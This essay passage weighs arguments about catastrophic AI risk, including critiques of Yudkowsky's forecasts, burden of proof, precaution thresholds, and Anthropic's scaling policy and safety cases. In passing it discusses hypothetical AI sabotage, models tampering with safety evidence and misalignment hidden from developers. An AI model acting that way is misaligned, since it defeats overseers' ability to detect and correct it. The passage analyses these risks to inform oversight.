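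Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, was concerned that people, especially newcomers, were adopting Yudkowsky's estimates out of respect for him, so he looked for evidence about Yudkowsky's false alarms. As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Two years later, he thought his own team had a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. Garfinkel also argued that in the 2000s Yudkowsky had been much too sure of a fast takeoff, given the large gaps in the case for it, and that he put too much weight on theorems about rational choice. He concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

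Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, and in the replies to *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a LessWrong reader asked why he hadn't chosen them some other way. Cherry-picking seriously limits their use for estimating a rate of false alarms, because two failures in three predictions would be a much worse record than two in thirty. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he found the examples, and that the post did too little to support its conclusion about deference. He also thought he might drop the example about rational choice, after commenters offered a more charitable reading of it.

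Another critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high-school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide a technology is about to kill everyone and devote years of their working lives to stopping it. He thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one, and so more relevant than a random youthful mistake.

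In the most substantial reply, Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people follow him too closely. But he argued that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that many researchers have no embarrassing predictions only because they never made a bold one. After correcting for the overconfidence, he would still take the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more seriously than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel thought this conflated whether Yudkowsky is unusually original with whether his probabilities are unusually accurate. He added that people who are first to hold a view may have adopted it before the evidence justified it.

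Ngo thought the exact probabilities seldom mattered much, but Shah gave an example where they do. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure Shah had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's, work to prevent human extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in only one case out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, that work matters in more than half of cases. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, in which case the work would matter in one case out of 20.

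Ngo is right about which ideas to examine, as is Garfinkel about how far to believe them. The published argument is enough to establish that the sharp left turn is worth studying, even without access to Yudkowsky's intuition. The intuition would be needed to raise a probability from, say, 40% to 95%, and for that purpose accuracy matters more than originality.

### Practice without results

A chess master can glance at a position and see that White is winning, well before working out why. Other people trust this judgement because the master has played thousands of games, each of which ended within hours in a result nobody could dispute. The master lost games by following bad instincts and learned from those losses.

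Intuitions about the sharp left turn haven't been trained this way, because nobody has built a system, watched it take the turn or fail to, and adjusted their instincts for the next one. Yudkowsky warns that geniuses from fields with quick, clear feedback may not do equally good work without it, and that funders can't tell good alignment research from bad "without me standing over their shoulders". But he lacks that feedback too, and nobody is checking his judgment. He also observes that if the first major failure kills everyone, a field never acquires the cynical old veterans who could warn newcomers, so he advises people to become cynical in advance. That may be prudent, but it doesn't give them the experience that a veteran's pessimism is based on.

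He may have had useful feedback on a narrower skill, finding flaws in other people's safety plans. When he points out a flaw and the plan's author accepts it, he learns that his instinct was sound. Years of this would justify predicting that the next plan will have a flaw too, but they would be weaker evidence that the flaw can't be repaired.

Agreement among experts could make up for some of this if they reached their views separately. If ten experts each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and their judgements are independent, a 10% probability rises to about 87%. If nine of them took their view from the tenth, it rises only to about 14%. Yudkowsky told Hubinger that a large part of the field is "myself wearing various trenchcoats", and that few people may have noticed. If he is right, much of the agreement with him is his own view repeated. Another difficulty, raised in the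 same LessWrong discussion of Garfinkel's post, is that researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky may not bother to engage with him, so the people who do would be a skewed sample.

Yudkowsky challenged Hubinger to name difficulties that *AGI ruin* left out, and Hubinger listed five off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for looking inside a model can't establish that it is safe without information about how it was trained. Yudkowsky thought the items on his own list were more central but encouraged Hubinger to keep going. The exchange provides a little independent evidence that Yudkowsky isn't the only person who can see such problems, but someone can agree that a problem has many difficulties without agreeing that people will fail to overcome them.

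MIRI could get an independent judgement of reasons that really are secret by letting a few sceptical researchers read the private material in confidence. The researchers could then say publicly which step of the argument it supports and how far it changed their minds. If they had written down their probabilities beforehand, everyone else could see the size of the change.

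## Who bears the burden of proof

Companies keep building AI whether or not anyone can check the reasons for fearing it. When neither side can prove its case, each tends to place the burden of proof on the other. Sceptics want proof from the people who predict extinction, while proponents of the sharp left turn want AI developers to prove that their systems won't cause it.

Both demands can be reasonable, because one is about belief and the other is about action. The evidential burden falls on whoever wants to move other people away from what they should believe before hearing any further argument. The practical burden is the requirement to show something before building a system or banning one. A forager who finds an unfamiliar mushroom should believe that it probably isn't deadly, since few species are, but still shouldn't serve it for dinner until somebody identifies it. Throwing it away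 may be sensible, but doing so doesn't show that the mushroom was poisonous.

### From belief to policy and back

In 2024, MIRI published a communications strategy that openly called for shutting down development of the most advanced AI. Barnett replied that MIRI's arguments were informal, relied on analogies, and made few new predictions about what would happen before the disaster it warned of. He thought it premature to shut down a whole field on that basis.

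Barnett and colleagues argue similarly in their 2025 essay that the case for expecting extinction has very little evidence behind it and is therefore a poor basis for public policy. That conclusion needs another premise, because weak evidence of a danger can justify an easy precaution, such as going back to check a gas tap you are fairly sure you turned off. Barnett supplied such a premise in his 2024 reply. He expects AI to be very good for people alive today, so he thinks shutting it down would deprive them of a great deal. But that loss would count against a shutdown even if MIRI's arguments were much better.

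Proponents can make the opposite mistake. The lack of an attractor well for alignment, which Soares points to, is a good reason not to assume that alignment will carry over, but it isn't enough to support his further claim that alignment will "predictably" fail to do so.

Barnett and a reader kept the two burdens separate in an exchange under his reply. The reader argued that, just as Leonardo da Vinci could guess from birds that people would fly, we can tell that something much cleverer than us is possible and could transform the world. Nobody knows how to make sure that it would be aligned, and the reader considered this enough reason for caution. Barnett said he did not dispute that superintelligence could be dangerous. He objected to the claim that doom this century is more than 80% likely without a global pause, which he took to be the view of several people at MIRI. His own estimate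 was below 20%.

### What technology's record implies

Barnett thinks the probability of doom should start low, because people have invented a great many things and none of them has wiped out humanity. In his view, a purely theoretical argument, especially a vague one, shouldn't raise that probability far. He adds that a theory strong enough to support near-certainty about the end of the world should also yield new predictions about the years before it.

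Another reader defended this last request with an example. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear next month, though perhaps not what colour it is. It seems fair that a theory doesn't have to predict everything that happens before the disaster, but should predict something about its own subject. The sharp left turn is about how well alignment carries over compared with ability, and its proponents have predicted much less about that than about the final disaster.

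How low the starting probability should be depends on what we compare AI with. Laplace's rule of succession is a rough way of turning a record into a probability. If something has happened in k out of n cases, and we began with no idea how common it was, the probability that it will happen in the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If we count 1,000 major technologies, none of which killed everyone, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/1,002 chance of doing so, or about 0.1%. Soares's comparison class has one member, the human species, whose goals did not match what natural selection favoured. With one mismatch in one case, the rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next case will also be a mismatch. But it gives 1/2 before we count any cases, so most of that figure comes from the starting assumption rather than the history of our species.

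The two numbers are also probabilities of different events. The 0.1% is for a technology killing everyone, and the 2/3 is for a mind's goals departing from what its training rewarded. Someone could accept both if they thought people would usually survive the mismatch and correct it.

The history of technology is more reassuring about extinction than about failure. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars, planes and electricity became safe because engineers fixed problems over successive versions. Many of those problems killed people, so this history gives no reason to expect a new kind of machine to work properly the first time it leaves familiar conditions. It suggests a low probability of extinction because people always survived to learn from the failures, but proponents deny that anyone would survive a superintelligence's failure. The history is also biased, because anyone alive to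 study it will find no technology that killed everyone, however likely that outcome was.

The choice of reference class strongly affects how much evidence a pessimist needs. Raising the probability of doom from 0.1% to 80% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 4,000. Starting from 10%, a ratio of 36 is enough. Barnett didn't say how far below 20% his estimate was, but if it was close to 20%, he can't have started from 0.1% and found the arguments worthless, because getting from 0.1% to 20% takes a ratio of about 250.

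I don't think either class should be the default. AI is a technology, and companies do revise it after failures, but cars don't make plans or have reasons to avoid being scrapped. A sceptic who defends the low figure has to argue that these differences don't matter much, just as Soares has to argue that AI training resembles natural selection in the relevant way.

### What a builder would have to show

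A proponent can leave the probability of disaster open and argue instead that the practical burden of proof falls on the builder. Someone who wants to build a machine that might kill other people should have to show that it won't, because those people mostly haven't agreed to the risk and can't undo the result. The builder also knows the machine best and has the money to test it. Regulators treat new medicines roughly this way. Since nothing makes alignment carry over by default, a builder can't meet this burden just by saying that nobody has proved the system dangerous.

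This argument leaves open how much the builder has to show, and Soares's own standard is much looser than the one regulators apply to medicines. In a footnote to his June 2022 post, he calls it "silly" to seek provable guarantees of safety and says he would count an AGI as "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That standard makes some sense as a target for people who believe that somebody will build AGI soon anyway and that the default odds are far worse, but much less sense as permission for a builder who could wait.

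Soares doesn't think the builder's task is impossible, either. He regards alignment as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, made trickier because people probably have to master it before they have spent much time working with general intelligences. He says it is "flatly false" that he is pessimistic because alignment is extraordinarily hard. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seems to be working on the hard parts. His forecast therefore depends partly on how the world assigns the practical burden. If governments made every developer solve those parts before going further, he would have less reason to expect disaster.

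People who want to ban AI also bear a burden of proof. A ban would impose a loss on everyone AI would have helped, such as a patient who would have had a new treatment years earlier. Those people haven't agreed to that loss any more than others have agreed to the risk from AI. Placing the burden on AI's builders doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of these two groups.

### How much probability a precaution needs

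A simple rule from decision theory puts the costs and the probabilities together. Suppose that a disaster with probability p would cause a loss L, and that a precaution costs C and lowers the probability by d. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + (p − d)L. The second is smaller when

d > C / L

A precaution that costs C and guards against a loss L is worthwhile when it reduces the probability of that loss by more than C/L. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 100, it has to reduce the probability by more than 1 percentage point, so it can be worthwhile even if the disaster is unlikely. But if it removes only a tenth of the risk, the total risk has to be above 10%.

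The figures below are invented, with the loss set at 100.

| Precaution | Cost | Probability it must avert | Share of the risk it removes | Total risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing before release | 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% |
| A short delay | 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| A long worldwide ban | 30 | 30% | 60% | 50% |

On these figures, someone who puts the risk at 80% should support all three. Someone who puts it at 15% should support the testing and the delay but reject the ban, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should reject all three. Barnett and MIRI could therefore agree on many policies while disagreeing completely about whether doom is likely. A vague argument that makes the risk seem between 10% and 40% is enough to justify the delay but falls well short of justifying the ban.

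The rule leaves open what to count in C and L. Barnett counts the benefits to people alive today, which makes C large for a ban. Someone who also counts all the people who might live in future centuries may set L at 10,000 instead of 100, without having learned anything new about AI, and the ban then has to avert only a 0.3% risk. A dispute that seems to be about evidence may therefore be about whose interests to count.

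The same feature leaves the rule open to abuse. A stranger could demand ten pounds and threaten to destroy a trillion lives unless he gets it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the victim thinks the loss is large enough, they should pay under the rule. If they refuse, the stranger can threaten many more lives. Nobody can tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion by thinking about it, so at this scale the decision depends only on the size of the claimed loss.

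Precautions can also carry tiny probabilities of disaster. A ban might push AI development towards more careless groups, or leave people without a tool they need in a pandemic. If it removes a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction but creates a two-in-a-billion chance, it does harm, and no one could measure the difference. The rule is useful only when there is enough evidence to show that a precaution lowers the overall risk, and roughly by how much.

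Soares thinks the chance of AI killing us is very large, and he says his argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Critics who accuse him of frightening people with a remote possibility are therefore wrong about his argument. But if his reasons for the large probability fail, he can't argue instead that the loss would be so great that even a small chance matters.

### Safety cases

Developers take on the burden of proof mainly by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide the conclusion into claims and give evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find any weak ones.

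AI companies first promised something stricter. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who developed the idea in 2023 describes the original policies as saying that it isn't safe to train a model with certain capabilities without certain protections. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, and promised to pause if it couldn't put the protections in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that it also dropped a promise to make an "affirmative case" once its models could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. They were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the old commitment always had an escape clause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had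 crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have been expensive.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that a developer "should make a strong argument" for safety at each of several thresholds. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone, because if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic does promise to require such an argument of itself, and to delay development if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Whether Anthropic has to prove safety therefore depends partly on how close its competitors are.

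The argument has to cover different things as models improve. Anthropic accepts that when sabotage by an AI first becomes plausible, the argument may be simple and rest mainly on what the model can't do. That argument fails as soon as the model can do it, and it doesn't show what the model's goals are. Anthropic recommends that by the time AI automates or dramatically accelerates AI research, there should be a strong argument that training hasn't given models dangerous goals, or that they are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It adds that reviewers should then consider whether AI systems have tampered with much of the evidence.

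Even this covers only the models a developer already has. The policy does not require evidence that alignment will hold in more capable ones. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If alignment weakens gradually, repeating the analysis for each model could catch the problem in time. It would offer much less protection against a sudden turn in a model already in use inside the company.

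Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a safety case of this sort. One of its main claims is that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only a weaker conclusion, "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A sharp left turn could make several of them fail together, because good results from weaker models would be misleading, and tests that a model took before the turn might be too.

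Anthropic acknowledges something close to this when it lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that capabilities and propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways) "might change suddenly with scale". The strong reading therefore appears in the safety case as a way the case might be wrong. A proponent could fairly say that a builder should have to rule this possibility out.

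A safety case also depends on who checks it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing. Outside reviewers can still find gaps. Anthropic's February report argued against too narrow a version of the danger, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

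### A threshold met on expectation

In November 2026, Anthropic based a decision about speed on a forecast. Its policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, which requires that the company "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace. Doubling means making two years' progress at the old rate in one year. If the old rate multiplied the effective scale of AI ninefold each year, the new one would multiply it 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

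*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed before going public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

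People who examined the same question disagreed about whether the observations were already enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from public material that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private figures, just short of a doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the line.

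Letting an expectation count is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof of acceleration will act late. Proponents give the same reason for acting before anyone has seen a sharp left turn. Anthropic's forecast has more evidence behind it, since the company can measure how fast its models have been improving, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. MIRI gave a similar reason for its secrecy in 2018, but in Anthropic's case METR saw the evidence and could publish its conclusions.

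Being wrong would also have had fairly minor consequences, as the decision rule would require for a forecast this hard to check. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, fuller records of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments and reports on the results. It doesn't by itself commit the company to stop. Some of the stricter duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, which is one that crosses the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross it. Zinner notes that the company was still evaluating the implications.

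None of this tests whether alignment keeps up with capabilities. The November decision is about how fast capabilities improve, and the alignment assessments it calls for examine how models behave now. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment requires it, so its staff could act if they came to expect that models would stop behaving well after the next large gain in ability. But the policy sets no threshold for that expectation, though it does set one for an expected doubling in speed.
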